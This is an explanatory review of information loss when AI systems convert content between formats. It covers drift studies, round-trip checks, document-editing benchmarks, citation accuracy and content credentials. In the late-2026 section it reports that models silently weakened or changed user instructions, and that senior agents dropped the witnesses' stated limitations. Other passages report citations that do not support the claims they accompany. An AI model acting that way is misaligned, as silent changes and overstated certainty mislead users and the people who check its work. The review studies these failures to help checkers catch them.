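A conversion can lose detail when a bottleneck passes on what something is but not its exact form. *MODUS* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that converts between 15 kinds of content, including photographs, captions and depth maps, which are pictures that record how far each point is from the camera. The model encodes every photograph twice. One encoder extracts high-level features, which roughly identify the objects, and the other keeps the fine detail needed to rebuild the image. The team measured the model's errors when it received one encoding or both.

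| What the model receives | Error in depth | Error in the angle of surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| High-level features only | 15.1 | 35.3 |
| Fine detail only | 6.9 | 20.0 |
| Both | 6.5 | 19.9 |

When the model had only high-level features, a chair in the photograph was still a chair in the depth map, but its shape had changed because the model had to fill it in from what chairs usually look like. When the model had only fine detail, it got shapes mostly right but showed a black display panel as an empty hole.

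This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the photograph and the task stay the same and only the information that gets through changes. The experiment deals with shapes, but counts could fail in the same way if the features record that there are chairs but not how many. That would fit captioning models' low scores for counting. A checker should therefore ask about shapes as well as counts and positions.

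In the same study, adding a step did not always increase the error. Converting a photograph directly into a map of surface angles gave an error of 20.0. Drawing the outlines first gave 19.9, while going through a set of high-level features gave 20.7. But the model could still use the original photograph in the last step. In many commercial pipelines, each model receives only the previous model's output, so this result may not apply to them.

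### Separate losses in drawing and reading

When a model draws a picture and then uses it, errors can also enter at two points, when it makes the drawing and when it reads it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking*, studied models that solve puzzles by alternating between text and pictures. In one maze, the model planned a route in words and drew a path that went through walls. It then looked at its drawing and wrote that the path hit no walls.

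The paper defines a separate loss for each point. Here d measures the difference between two descriptions of a scene:

Rendering loss = d(what the text asked for, what the picture shows)

Reading loss = d(what the picture shows, what the next text reports)

Total loss = Σ (α × rendering loss + β × reading loss)

The sum runs over all the steps, and α and β set the weight of each loss. Suppose a script describes a lift with a sign that reads "closed", but the generated picture shows a sign that reads "out of order". That is a rendering loss. If a captioning model then gives the sign's text as "closed", that is a reading loss. The caption matches the script even though the picture is wrong, so comparing only the two texts would miss both errors.

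Li and colleagues argue that the losses make each other worse, since a bad picture is harder to read correctly and a misread picture leads to worse instructions for the next one. Their remedy, MoTiF, trains the model to reduce each loss in turn, without rewarding it for solving the puzzle. In the first stage, they replace some pictures in worked solutions with wrong ones and train the model to notice the mistake, then either redraw the picture or continue without it. In the second, the model draws several pictures from the same instructions, a model judge decides whether each matches the correct one, and training makes the successful drawings more likely.

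Average accuracy on four kinds of puzzle rose from 25.4 percent for the original model, Bagel, to 67.2 percent after the first stage and 71.0 percent after the second. Bagel had no special training on these puzzles, while MoTiF's training material came from thousands of solved examples of each kind. The published comparison does not include a version of Bagel trained on the same examples without the deliberate errors, so much of the first gain may come from ordinary practice.

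The second stage is a better test because it starts from a model that has already had this practice. The judge's score for drawing rose from 64.7 to 70.9, while the score for reading pictures fell from 65.5 to 64.5. Drawing improved without any improvement in reading, which supports measuring the two separately. Accuracy on the puzzles rose by 3.8 points.

### Differences that the format doesn't explain

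If handing content from one model to another caused the errors, a single model that both reads and draws should make fewer. *Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?* (Chung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ACON, a collection of 1,000 images. It compared four single models with pairs of separate models, mainly by converting content to the other format and back.

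The single models had no consistent advantage. When the models described an image and redrew it from the description, Seed-X alone got 61.8 percent of yes-or-no questions about the original right. Qwen2VL and VILA-U got 63.4 percent together, with Qwen2VL writing the description and VILA-U drawing from it. Chameleon did worse drawing from its own descriptions than most other models did drawing from them. The team found a weak sign of consistency only when it edited the content between the two conversions.

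All the models date from 2024 or earlier. They differ in training as well as design, so the study can't isolate the effect of a shared design. It does suggest that a buyer should test how well a system performs each conversion rather than assume that one model for everything will be more faithful.

Speed settings can change an output even when the source, model and format stay the same. In *Faster but Different*, Dou and Shu (2026) had the model LLaDA-V describe 300 images with and without a common acceleration method. LLaDA-V starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. The accelerated version saves time by reusing earlier calculations and processes the image afresh in only 4 of 128 steps.

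The acceleration cut the time per description from 73 seconds to between 6 and 7. But the accelerated descriptions scored only about 41 for word overlap with the normal ones, on a scale where 100 means identical vocabularies. The normal version described one painting as a Rembrandt-style street scene with a man on a horse, and the accelerated version described it as an ancient Roman courtyard with ruins. In a check of 50 pairs with low overlap, 25 had a real change of content, 8 were harmless paraphrases and 17 were a mixture.

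Two people compared 50 pairs of descriptions with the images, without knowing which setting had produced which description, and found no difference in the average number of factual errors. The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and the two people often disagreed. Anyone who compares formats should still keep the speed settings fixed, or they may blame the format for a change that acceleration caused. Processing the image afresh at every step made 40 of 50 descriptions identical to the normal ones and still saved about a quarter of the time.

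### Do errors grow with the distance between formats?

The research supports only a weak version of the idea that a conversion between distant formats, such as text to video, loses more than one between similar formats, such as a report to a memo. Hua and colleagues found that pictures of objects reduced accuracy more than pictures of words, which are closer to text. But Sun and colleagues found that images of real pages sometimes worked better than text, and Claude followed passages more faithfully when they were given as images. The loss from the same change also varied more than tenfold between models. There is no agreed measure of the distance between formats, and ranking them by measured error rates can mislead when error detectors work less well on audio than on images.

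It is safer to say that errors depend on which details get through each step and what the model does with them. This explains why a model can keep a chair in a picture but change its shape, or read a maths problem correctly but skip the working.

In the missing comparison, one model would turn each document in a set into a text, slides, an audio summary and a video, all with the same number of words, and people would check all four against the same list of claims. Most of the experiments above change the format of the source and then ask questions about it, so they provide little evidence about errors in a finished video. The reporters who found errors in one-minute videos of their stories had no texts of the same length by the same model to compare them with, so nobody can tell which errors came from shortening the story and which came from turning it into a video.

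## Converting back and forth to measure drift

Having people check every output against a claim list is slow, so researchers often measure loss with a round trip. They convert the content to another format, convert it back, and compare the final version with the original. Both are in the same format, so a program can compare them without anyone judging the intermediate version.

### One round trip

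Suppose the building manager has one model turn the lift email into a slide, then gives a second model only the slide and asks it to write the email. If the new email has all eight claims, the slide seems to have kept them. In this example, though, comparing the two emails gives the wrong result about the slide every time.

| Slide | Email written from the slide | Round trip | Slide itself |
|---|---|---|---|
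| "Deliveries: Dock 2" | "Send deliveries to Dock 2, not to reception." | Pass | Incomplete |
| "Closed Monday 9 to Thursday 13 March" | "Closed from Monday 9 to Thursday 12 March" | Pass | Wrong |
| "Firefighters can still use the lift" | No mention of firefighters | Fail | Correct |

The instruction about reception passes the check because deliveries usually go there, so the second model can guess the missing half. The end date passes because the second model corrects the slide's mistake without flagging it, since 13 March isn't a Thursday. The claim about firefighters fails only because the second model leaves it out.

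Using a different model for the return step makes shared habits less likely to hide an error, though many models would make the same guess about reception. The manager should also delete the slide's speaker notes before this step, since a copy of the email there would guarantee a pass. When a round trip fails, comparing the slide with the claim list shows which step went wrong.

A round trip suits conversions that should keep everything, such as a translation or a change of file format. A summary will always fail this test because it leaves things out on purpose. Even when nothing should be lost, a round trip is better for choosing which outputs to inspect than for approving them.

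### Captioning a generated picture

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *TIT-Score*, use a round trip to judge pictures made from long prompts. A vision-language model describes the picture without seeing the prompt. An embedding model then turns the prompt and the description into lists of numbers, as CLIP does, and the score is the cosine between them:

TIT-Score = cos(prompt, description of the picture)

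In a second version, a language model reads both texts and rates their similarity.

The team tested the method on 200 prompts averaging more than 250 words. Thirteen image generators made pictures from each prompt, and 15 people compared the pictures in pairs, which gave 12,832 pairs with a clear winner. The table shows how often each method's choice matched people's.

| Method | Agreement with people (percent) |
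|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 48.5 |
| VQAScore | 58.2 |
| LMM4LMM, a model trained to judge pictures | 59.2 |
| TIT-Score, with descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 |
| Best version with a language model comparing the texts | 66.5 |

Even the best version was wrong about one pair in three, while guessing would be wrong about half the time. It was much better at ranking the generators over all 200 prompts, where its order had a correlation of 0.93 with people's. It is therefore useful for choosing a generator but is weak evidence about any one picture.

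The scores also fall in a narrow range. In one example, the pictures that people ranked first and last of the 13 scored 0.77 and 0.70. To find out what is wrong with a picture, a checker should read the description itself and look for each vital claim. The description may also mention an unwanted addition such as smoke, which question-based scores may miss because they take their questions from the prompt. If a claim is missing from the description, the checker still has to look at the picture, because the description may have left out something the picture shows.

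### What later steps can't recover

Information theory sets a limit on what a chain of conversions can preserve. If a second output depends on the source only through the first output, it can't contain more information about the source than the first output does. This is the data processing inequality:

If X → Y → Z, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

X is the source, Y is the first output, and Z is an output made from Y alone. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits someone learns about X by seeing Y.

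Suppose the lift is equally likely to reopen on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday or Friday. An email that names the day gives 2 bits of information. A slide that has only "early in the week" or "late in the week" gives 1 bit. A video made from the slide may name Friday, which sounds more precise, but it still gives at most 1 bit and will name the wrong day half the time.

A model can't overcome this limit with general knowledge. If it always writes "not to reception", it will be right about the manager's email but wrong about an email that sends deliveries to reception. Since the phrase is the same in both cases, a reader can't tell from it which email the model was given.

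A step can preserve everything without violating the inequality, and a tidy slide made from rambling notes may be much clearer than the notes. Most importantly, the limit applies only while the source is unavailable. A manager who still has the email can make the video from the email instead of the slide, or give the video model both, so that any detail missing from the slide is available again.

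### Alternating between text and pictures

The inequality sets a limit but doesn't predict how much a real model will lose. Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *The Telephone Game*, measured this with a test called the Semantic Drift Protocol. It has two kinds of chain:

- A text-first chain turns a text into an image, captions the image, draws the caption, and so on.
- An image-first chain starts by captioning an image, then draws the caption and continues in the same way.

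At each step, embedding models compare the output with the original input instead of the previous output.

The first score is Mean Cumulative Drift, or MCD:

S(g) = average similarity between the original input and the output at step g

MCD = [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(G)] ÷ G

G is the number of steps. Despite the name, a higher value means less drift. Mollah and colleagues calculate the score separately for each combination of formats, such as the original text compared with later images, and average the results.

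MCD cannot separate the loss in the first step from the drift after it. A model with similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 gets an MCD of 0.6, and so does a model that stays at 0.6 throughout. Judging how long a chain can safely be requires the score at each step.

The second score, Multi-Generation GenEval, uses GenEval's object detector to check every picture in the chain for the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in the original prompt. It averages the accuracy over six kinds of task and then over all the steps.

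The team calculated MCD for seven systems on 400 image-text pairs, half from a collection with unusual objects and half from one with very detailed descriptions. BAGEL, Show-o, VILA-U, Janus 1.3B and Janus Pro 7B each use one model for both directions. BLIP3-o adds a separate image generator, and the seventh system pairs two independent models, LLaVA 1.5 for captions and SDXL for images.

BAGEL drifted least on both scores. In the text-first chains, its final captions still had a similarity of about 0.65 to the original text, while VILA-U fell below 0.40. In the image-first chains, Janus 1.3B started well, at 0.6, but had one of the steeper declines. BAGEL and Show-o got similar object scores on their first pictures and differed only in later rounds. LLaVA with SDXL did well on objects but poorly on MCD, so it could keep the named objects while losing the rest of the scene.

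Details of where objects were and which object had which colour deteriorated fastest. Counts also disappeared quickly, often because a caption replaced a number with a vague word, such as "some dogs" for "three dogs", so the next picture could show any number. In other chains, a brown bus became yellow and a baseball bat became a spoon.

People's rankings of the seven systems correlated strongly with MCD (above 0.8 in magnitude). But the people judged only single conversions, so this doesn't show that the scores are accurate for later steps. Picture size may also explain part of the difference between systems, because VILA-U's pictures had a sixteenth as many pixels as BAGEL's.

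### Twelve motifs after a hundred rounds

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, studied where longer chains end up. They ran each of 100 varied scene descriptions through 100 rounds of image generation and captioning, once at each of seven settings for caption randomness, for a total of 700 chains. SDXL, an image generator from 2023, generated the images, and an early version of LLaVA captioned them.

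One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal. It moved to people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious room decorated in red. A clustering program sorted the final descriptions from all 700 chains into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

The number 12 is approximate, because the same method produced between 14 and 20 groups when the team applied it to each randomness setting separately. The convergence appeared at every setting, and when the team tried all combinations of four image generators and four captioning models.

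This suggests that when a chain loses its source's specific content, typical content from the training data takes its place. The instructions probably added to the effect. They required a "vivid, artistic" description of at most 50 words, which leaves little room for detail and may favour dramatic scenery. Chains with plainer, longer captions might drift more slowly, but Hintze and colleagues couldn't compare caption lengths fairly because their similarity measure behaves differently on long texts.

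The captioning model explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much changed from one step to the next, while the image generator explained only 0.2 percent. Someone who has to run such a chain will therefore probably gain more from a better captioner, or from a person who corrects the captions, than from a better image generator.

### Does it matter which format comes first?

Chains that start from text are likely to drift further, for two reasons. A short text leaves many details unspecified, so the first picture has to invent them, and the next caption includes them as if they came from the source. A text can also contain things that a picture can't show, such as the prime minister's plan to sell a peace deal, and these disappear in the first step. Hintze and colleagues left the first picture out of their analysis because their elaborate opening prompts were hard to recover from an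 image.

An image already shows specific faces, furniture and colours, so a detailed caption of it leaves less room for the next picture to vary. But the first caption can also lose a lot of detail, such as the breeds of cats and dogs.

Neither study shows that text-first chains drift more. Mollah and colleagues found differences between the two kinds of chain, but they compared texts with one embedding model and images with another, so a similarity of 0.6 between texts isn't equivalent to 0.6 between images.

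Drift is also not always unfaithful. When the picture for "a happy day" changed from a wedding to a walk in a garden, both versions fitted the original words. If the chain had started from the wedding photograph, the garden would have been an error. A checker should therefore test whether the last output contradicts the source, as well as how far it has moved.

### Translating there and back

Content can drift over repeated conversions even when every version is text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times. They mainly used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

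In one article, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, the article said that a bus was fined $50,000 because of a large rock. After 100 rounds, it said that a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

To measure the loss, the team scored each new version with *FActScore*, using the original text as the reference. On news articles, Llama's average rate of loss was more than four times as high through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues think this is partly because the models saw less Thai in training. Chains that passed through both French and Thai, with different models taking turns, did far worse. After ten rounds, the original supported only 5 to 8 percent of the facts in the final text.

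The wording of the instruction made a difference. The team compared three versions on 30 articles:

- The simplest asked only for a translation from one language to the other.
- The standard one added that the model should preserve all the meaning and return nothing except the translation.
- The strictest one also told the model not to add, omit or modify any details.

Stricter instructions preserved more of the original, as did lowering the randomness of the output. With almost no randomness, Llama lost a little in the first two rounds through French and then stayed stable. Stable output can still be wrong, because an error from the second round will still be there in the hundredth. Low randomness in the captions did not stop the drift in Hintze and colleagues' loops, where the image generator introduced new randomness each time.

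Both measures take almost no effort, so they are worth using in any chain. But the experiment used models that are tiny by current standards, and nobody translates a document 100 times, so its rates of loss are weak evidence of how much a current model would lose in one translation.

### Edits that a model then undoes

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) presents DELEGATE-52, a larger test that is closer to ordinary office work. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts and recipes to subtitles and sheet music. Each task pairs an edit with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original.

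The researchers tested 19 models on chains of ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. Each edit took place in a new session that included some irrelevant documents. For every kind of document, a program extracted the important content and compared it with the original. In a recipe, for instance, it would penalise a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter but not one from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms.

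| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a sudden loss of 10 points or more (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

The three best models, all frontier models at the time, lost about 25 percent on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50 percent. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can give a misleading ranking.

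Results also depended on the kind of document. Python code came through almost intact, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score for only 11 of the 52 kinds of document. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. These errors are harder to notice than deletions because the document still looks complete.

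Longer documents lost more, and letting the models use tools to edit files didn't help. In a small extra test of image editing, nine models did much worse than the text models. None scored above 65 after one round trip, and the best scored about 30 after ten.

DELEGATE-52 can also give false passes, because a model that carries out only part of an edit has less to undo. A model judge reviewed 12,409 edits and classed 16.7 percent as only partly done, so the true losses may be somewhat larger than the scores indicate.

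The researchers also compared their programs with general similarity measures. On documents whose length didn't indicate how damaged they were, even the best measure, GPT-5.4 as a judge, had a correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores. Embedding models and model judges tended to score damaged documents too high because they still looked similar to the originals. TIT-Score and MCD also use embeddings, so they may miss a single wrong number too.

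### Is the loss even?

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* put the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 percent over 20 edits, and at less than 1 percent on average for Python. The range matches the paper's five best models, while the 25 percent figure is the average for the top three.

Microsoft, whose researchers ran the study, calls it a stress test with little human checking between steps. The study didn't measure whether users got what they needed, and it gave the models only basic tools. These are fair limits. Commercial products can also add checks that catch some of these errors, though Microsoft doesn't give figures for how much they help.

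If every edit lost the same share of what remained, the loss per edit would be small:

Share kept per edit = (share kept at the end)^(1/20)

A total loss of 19 percent over 20 edits averages about 1 percent per edit (0.81^(1/20) ≈ 0.990), and a total loss of 34 percent averages about 2 percent (0.66^(1/20) ≈ 0.979). A manager might conclude that one or two edits are harmless.

In most round trips the best models kept almost everything, but in a few they lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. These sudden failures caused about 80 percent of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 19 points on average, but 62 percent of its runs never had a sudden failure. The failures made up 86 percent of its total loss, or roughly 40 points for each affected run, so few documents lost close to the average.

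Scores also didn't fall at a constant rate in the longer runs. In a version with 100 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 72.9 after 20. If it had kept losing the same proportion of its score every 20 edits, it would have ended at about 21, but it ended at 58.7. This may be partly because the longer runs repeated the same few edits, so the damage those edits tend to cause had already happened.

Rare, severe errors also make a system hard to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a sudden failure in 6.5 percent of first round trips. If failures are independent, someone who tries one round trip on each of ten documents has about a 51 percent chance of seeing none. Checking a sample of outputs is a reasonable way to estimate a small, steady loss, but it could easily miss a ruined document. It is better to run a quick automatic check on every document, such as comparing the number of entries, the totals and the dates before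 and after each step.

### Evidence from late 2026

The models in DELEGATE-52 date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably lose less. The score for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Two studies of newer systems suggest that greater capability alone won't eliminate some kinds of loss.

In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting agreed payment terms, and counted how often they weakened or changed an instruction without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8 percent of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 percent, compared with an average of 5.8 percent for the other 13 models. Each task involved a single draft, so the study doesn't show what happens over a chain of steps. But if a later step receives only the softened terms, nothing in its input shows that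 the original was stricter.

Su (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested a short chain in which several AI agents, called witnesses, write reports and a senior agent turns them into a final answer. Across eight models, senior agents rarely repeated a planted procedural error, but in up to 65 percent of the claims they cited, they omitted limitations that the witnesses had stated. Reminding senior agents of their duties reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. Anyone checking such a final answer should compare its hedges with the witnesses' wording, because the answer may agree with every fact in the reports and still sound more certain than any witness did.

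## Keeping the output traceable to its source

Comparing a final answer with the reports behind it works only if someone has kept the reports. The same applies to any conversion. Checking an output against its source remains possible if three conditions hold:

- The source still exists, and the checker has access to it.
- The checker can match each part of the output to a part of the source.
- The comparison costs little enough that someone will make it.

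Readers can easily lose access to the sources when a conversion is shared. Google's *Generate Video Overviews in NotebookLM*, a help page that uses the product's old name, describes three ways to share a video. Sharing a link to the video or sharing the whole notebook gives the viewer access to the notebook, which holds the sources. Someone who receives the downloaded file gets only the video and can't check it against the sources. Sources also change, so whoever makes the conversion should keep a dated copy of the version the model received.

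Checking a converted output is much faster when each claim points to its source passage. Suppose a model turns a long report into a video with 80 claims. If finding the right passage takes three minutes per claim, finding them all takes four hours. If every claim comes with a correct pointer, the checker only has to compare the claim with the passage, which at 20 seconds each takes less than half an hour in total. Pointers save this time only if they are right, and models often get them wrong.

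### What a citation proves

A citation points to a place in the source, but the claim may not be there. A program can confirm that the place exists. *DocTrace* (2026) did this for a system that answers questions about long documents and cites numbered blocks of the page. Among answers with a valid chain of evidence, 99.5 percent of the cited blocks existed. The check used fixed rules and no model, so it is exact and takes little compute, but it doesn't test whether a block supports the answer.

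A real citation may not fully support the claim it is attached to. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), AI agents answered biomedical research questions with citations. A model judge reviewed 3,342 real citations by DeepSeek-V4 and found that 41 percent fully supported the claim, 46 percent partly supported it and 13 percent did not support it. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

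*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked sentence-level citations in web research reports. For frontier models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. GPT-5.4's rate of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 percent as the limit on its tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The test applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences the citation was never meant to cover. Converting a single document should also be easier than open-ended research. Still, a working link to a page on the right topic is weak evidence for a particular date or amount.

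Even a citation that supports the claim doesn't show that the model used the cited passage. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of its internal calculations between the two runs. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. If the source supports the claim, it hardly matters for that output whether the model used it. But a model that answers from memory and then adds a matching citation may do the same with the next document, even if that document contradicts its memory.

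Citations should also be as specific as possible. *PaperTrail* notes that links to whole documents, paragraphs or sentences can hide errors, such as a claim that wrongly combines two sources. Its interface splits the papers and the answer into claims and matches them, which also shows what the answer left out. On a slide with four claims, a separate citation for each is therefore better than one list of sources at the bottom.

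### Time stamps into recordings

A time stamp can save someone from watching an hour of video, but the model writes it and can get it wrong. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* asked models to cite both the kind of signal and the time, as in "audio, 0:42–0:46". On videos with plots and other detailed visuals, Gemini 3 Pro answered 86 percent of the questions correctly, but human graders scored its citations 24.8 out of 100 for how well they supported its claims. They graded only ten examples from this collection, and an automatic judge gave the same model 67.3 on a larger sample, so the true level is uncertain. Some models that can't process sound still cited the soundtrack, in up to 31.6 percent of their references.

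A model may also write the wrong time for events late in a long recording. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026) examined TimeLens-8B, a model trained on videos of at most 500 seconds. When the correct time was 1,000 seconds or more, the model dropped a digit in 273 of 489 written times. For example, it might write 106.5 seconds (1:46) for an event at 1,065 seconds (17:45). A program that rejects times after the end of the recording wouldn't catch this.

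Other methods search for the evidence instead of asking the model to write a time. *TimeProVe* (2026) measured how well the selected spans overlapped the correct ones in long videos of everyday activities:

Overlap = time in both spans ÷ time in either span × 100

If the evidence runs from 100 to 120 seconds and the citation from 110 to 130, they share 10 of the 30 seconds they cover together, an overlap of 33%. The paper's method averaged 22.3%, even with a 10-second margin around the evidence. That was more than twice the score of a method that captions fixed-length clips and traces each answer to a clip. A checker should therefore play some of the recording on either side of a time stamp before rejecting the claim.

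Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, measure which parts of the source a model used while writing. Their method relies on attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. It divides a recording into seconds and calculates a score for each:

Score of a second for a sentence = sum of the attention weights from the sentence's words to that second

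The method marks a second of audio or video as evidence if its score is at least 1.5 times the average of the others. To test this, the team replaced the highest-scoring seconds with silence or black frames. This made the model's original sentence less probable than hiding the same number of random seconds did. On audio, the highest-scoring seconds mattered more to the answer than the ones the models themselves cited.

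The scores matched the evidence people had marked fairly well in documents (0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only slightly better than chance in video (0.64). The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which users of most commercial products don't have. Even when a model uses the right second of a recording, it can still misunderstand it.

Requiring better citations may also make answers less accurate. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, having Gemini 3 Flash work through a structured program raised its citation score by 9.6 points on average but lowered its answer accuracy by 7.4 points. Adding citations after the answer leaves the answer unchanged. This generally worked better for things people can see or hear directly, but in harder tasks it attached reasoning steps to unrelated moments.

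### Regions of a page

For a figure or table, a model can cite the page and draw a box around the relevant part. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,897 questions about PDFs averaging about 41 pages. They hid one region at a time and checked whether a model could still answer, to find out which regions were essential. They dropped any question for which no single region was essential, so the test leaves out facts that a document repeats.

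| Model | Score for answers | Score when the region must also be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

The three models score almost the same when only the answer counts, so a good answer score is a poor guide to how easy a model's work is to check. Training can help smaller models cite better. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), it raised a small model's combined score from 22.4 to 33.8, which is still too low to rely on.

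A correct box around a chart shows only that the evidence is in the chart. The checker still has to read the value and, if the claim is a total or a comparison, redo the calculation or comparison. The format in *VisProve* (2026) helps by storing each region's page, section and position, and how the region relates to the answer.

### A script kept between document and video

A finished video has no searchable sentences. A stored script solves this if it lists each piece of narration with its time, picture and source passage. *VIS-Ground* (2026) uses a similar structure in a test of interactive video stories, turning 250 source passages into scenes with the relevant source facts attached.

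*Helping Figures Tell their Story!* (Mondal, Baghirov and Boyd-Graber, 2026) describes MINARD, a system that uses such a script to generate a video explaining a diagram from a research paper. MINARD first retrieves the caption and every passage that discusses the diagram. One group of models writes the narration from this evidence, and four others check it for unsupported claims, omissions, a confusing order and poor emphasis. The system also lists the labels and shapes in the diagram, without access to the narration. It then links each sentence of the narration to items on that list, and a program deletes any link to an item that isn't on the list.

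MINARD can therefore highlight the wrong box but not one that doesn't exist. It also shows the original diagram, while general video generators such as Veo invented details. People preferred its narration in 74 percent of comparisons and its highlighting in 63 percent, but these preferences don't measure how many errors remained.

The finished video can still differ from its script, so the checker has to compare the script with the source and the video with the script. Checking the video against the script is much easier when a program assembles the video from fixed text and existing images.

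### When the check is also a conversion

Most automatic checks first turn the picture or video into text, such as a caption, a transcript or a list of objects, and then compare that text with the source. This extra conversion can also lose or add content.

A vision-language model can hide a spelling error in the source by correcting it. If a caption in the lift video reads "Delivreies: Dock 2", the model may transcribe it as "Deliveries: Dock 2", and the check will pass. In tests on misspelled pages, Lee and colleagues found that the risk depends on word length. Qwen3-VL-4B corrected up to 10 percent of misspelled words with four to six letters but none with more than eight. Many names and days of the week are short, so they may be at risk. The test instructions asked for all the text but didn't mention misspellings, so asking for an exact copy might help.

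A checker can't assume that a model will correct every misspelling in the source, either. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which tests transcription of historical documents from Uruguay, a Qwen 3.6 model corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes".

The conversion can also make a check report an error that isn't there. If the lift video mentioned the firefighters only in a caption, a check of the soundtrack would report that a vital claim was missing, although viewers could read it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found a similar problem in the audit of Gemini's video citations, where some claims that seemed unsupported had support on screen.

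Some checks ignore pictures. *X+Slides* (2026) describes one that extracts claims from the visible text of slides and labels each as supported, weakly supported, unsupported, not verifiable or contradicted. Because it checks only the text, it would miss the mismatch if a slide said "Deliveries: Dock 2" beside a photograph of the reception desk.

*SlideChain* (2025) has several vision-language models read the same slide, because they often interpret it differently. A person can then check the slide wherever the models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the models may make the same errors. Saving the caption or transcript used in the check also helps a person see, when a verdict looks wrong, whether the error was in the output or in the check's own conversion.

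### Leaving less to check

Some design choices prevent errors, so there is less to check afterwards.

| Design choice | What it prevents | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| A program copies numbers and quotations | Changed digits and altered quotations | Whether each item is in the right place and keeps its context |
| The output reuses the original figure | Changes to values and labels in redrawing | Cropping, legibility and the claim beside the figure |
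| Code draws the chart from a data file | Bars that don't match the data | The data file, units and axis |
| A label marks an image as an illustration | Viewers mistaking it for a record of the event | Whether the image still suggests something false |

To copy by program, the model writes a sentence with a slot for the end date, and software fills in "Thursday 12 March" from the claim list. For a quotation, the model gives the positions of the first and last characters, and software copies the text between them. Onweller and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Citations API already returns pointers to exact characters in a document. The copied words will be right, but the selection can still mislead. For example, "Reopen the lift on Friday" appears word for word in the manager's email, but quoting only those words leaves out the hedges on either side.

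Reusing a figure is usually safer than redrawing it, unless the text becomes too small to read. The slide test by Zhao and colleagues gives full marks to an original chart only if it is clearly legible. If the chart has to change, the data file and the code should stay with the slide.

Labels are the weakest of the four because they depend on viewers noticing them. They also don't correct a false suggestion, such as the one made by showing the photograph of the reception desk with the words "Dock 2".

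Having a model look up evidence before it writes each slide also helps, but less than exact copying does. When Zhao and colleagues removed this step from their slide generator, its average score on long documents fell from 6.71 to 5.25 out of 10. Even with the step, the documents supported only about half the claims on its slides.

### What content credentials record

Content credentials are signed records attached to a picture, video or other file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) defines provenance as the origin and history of digital content, including edits. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the record can also describe any use of AI, and cameras, editing software and image generators can attach one.

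None of this shows that the content agrees with a source. The version of the lift video with the photographs in the wrong order could have valid credentials. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows that the protected record hasn't changed since someone signed it. It can't reveal an unrecorded edit or prove that a scene is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which criticises the standard, adds that software can detect changes only in certain parts of the file.

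Missing credentials don't prove anything either, because using them is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. A watermark may survive and link to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

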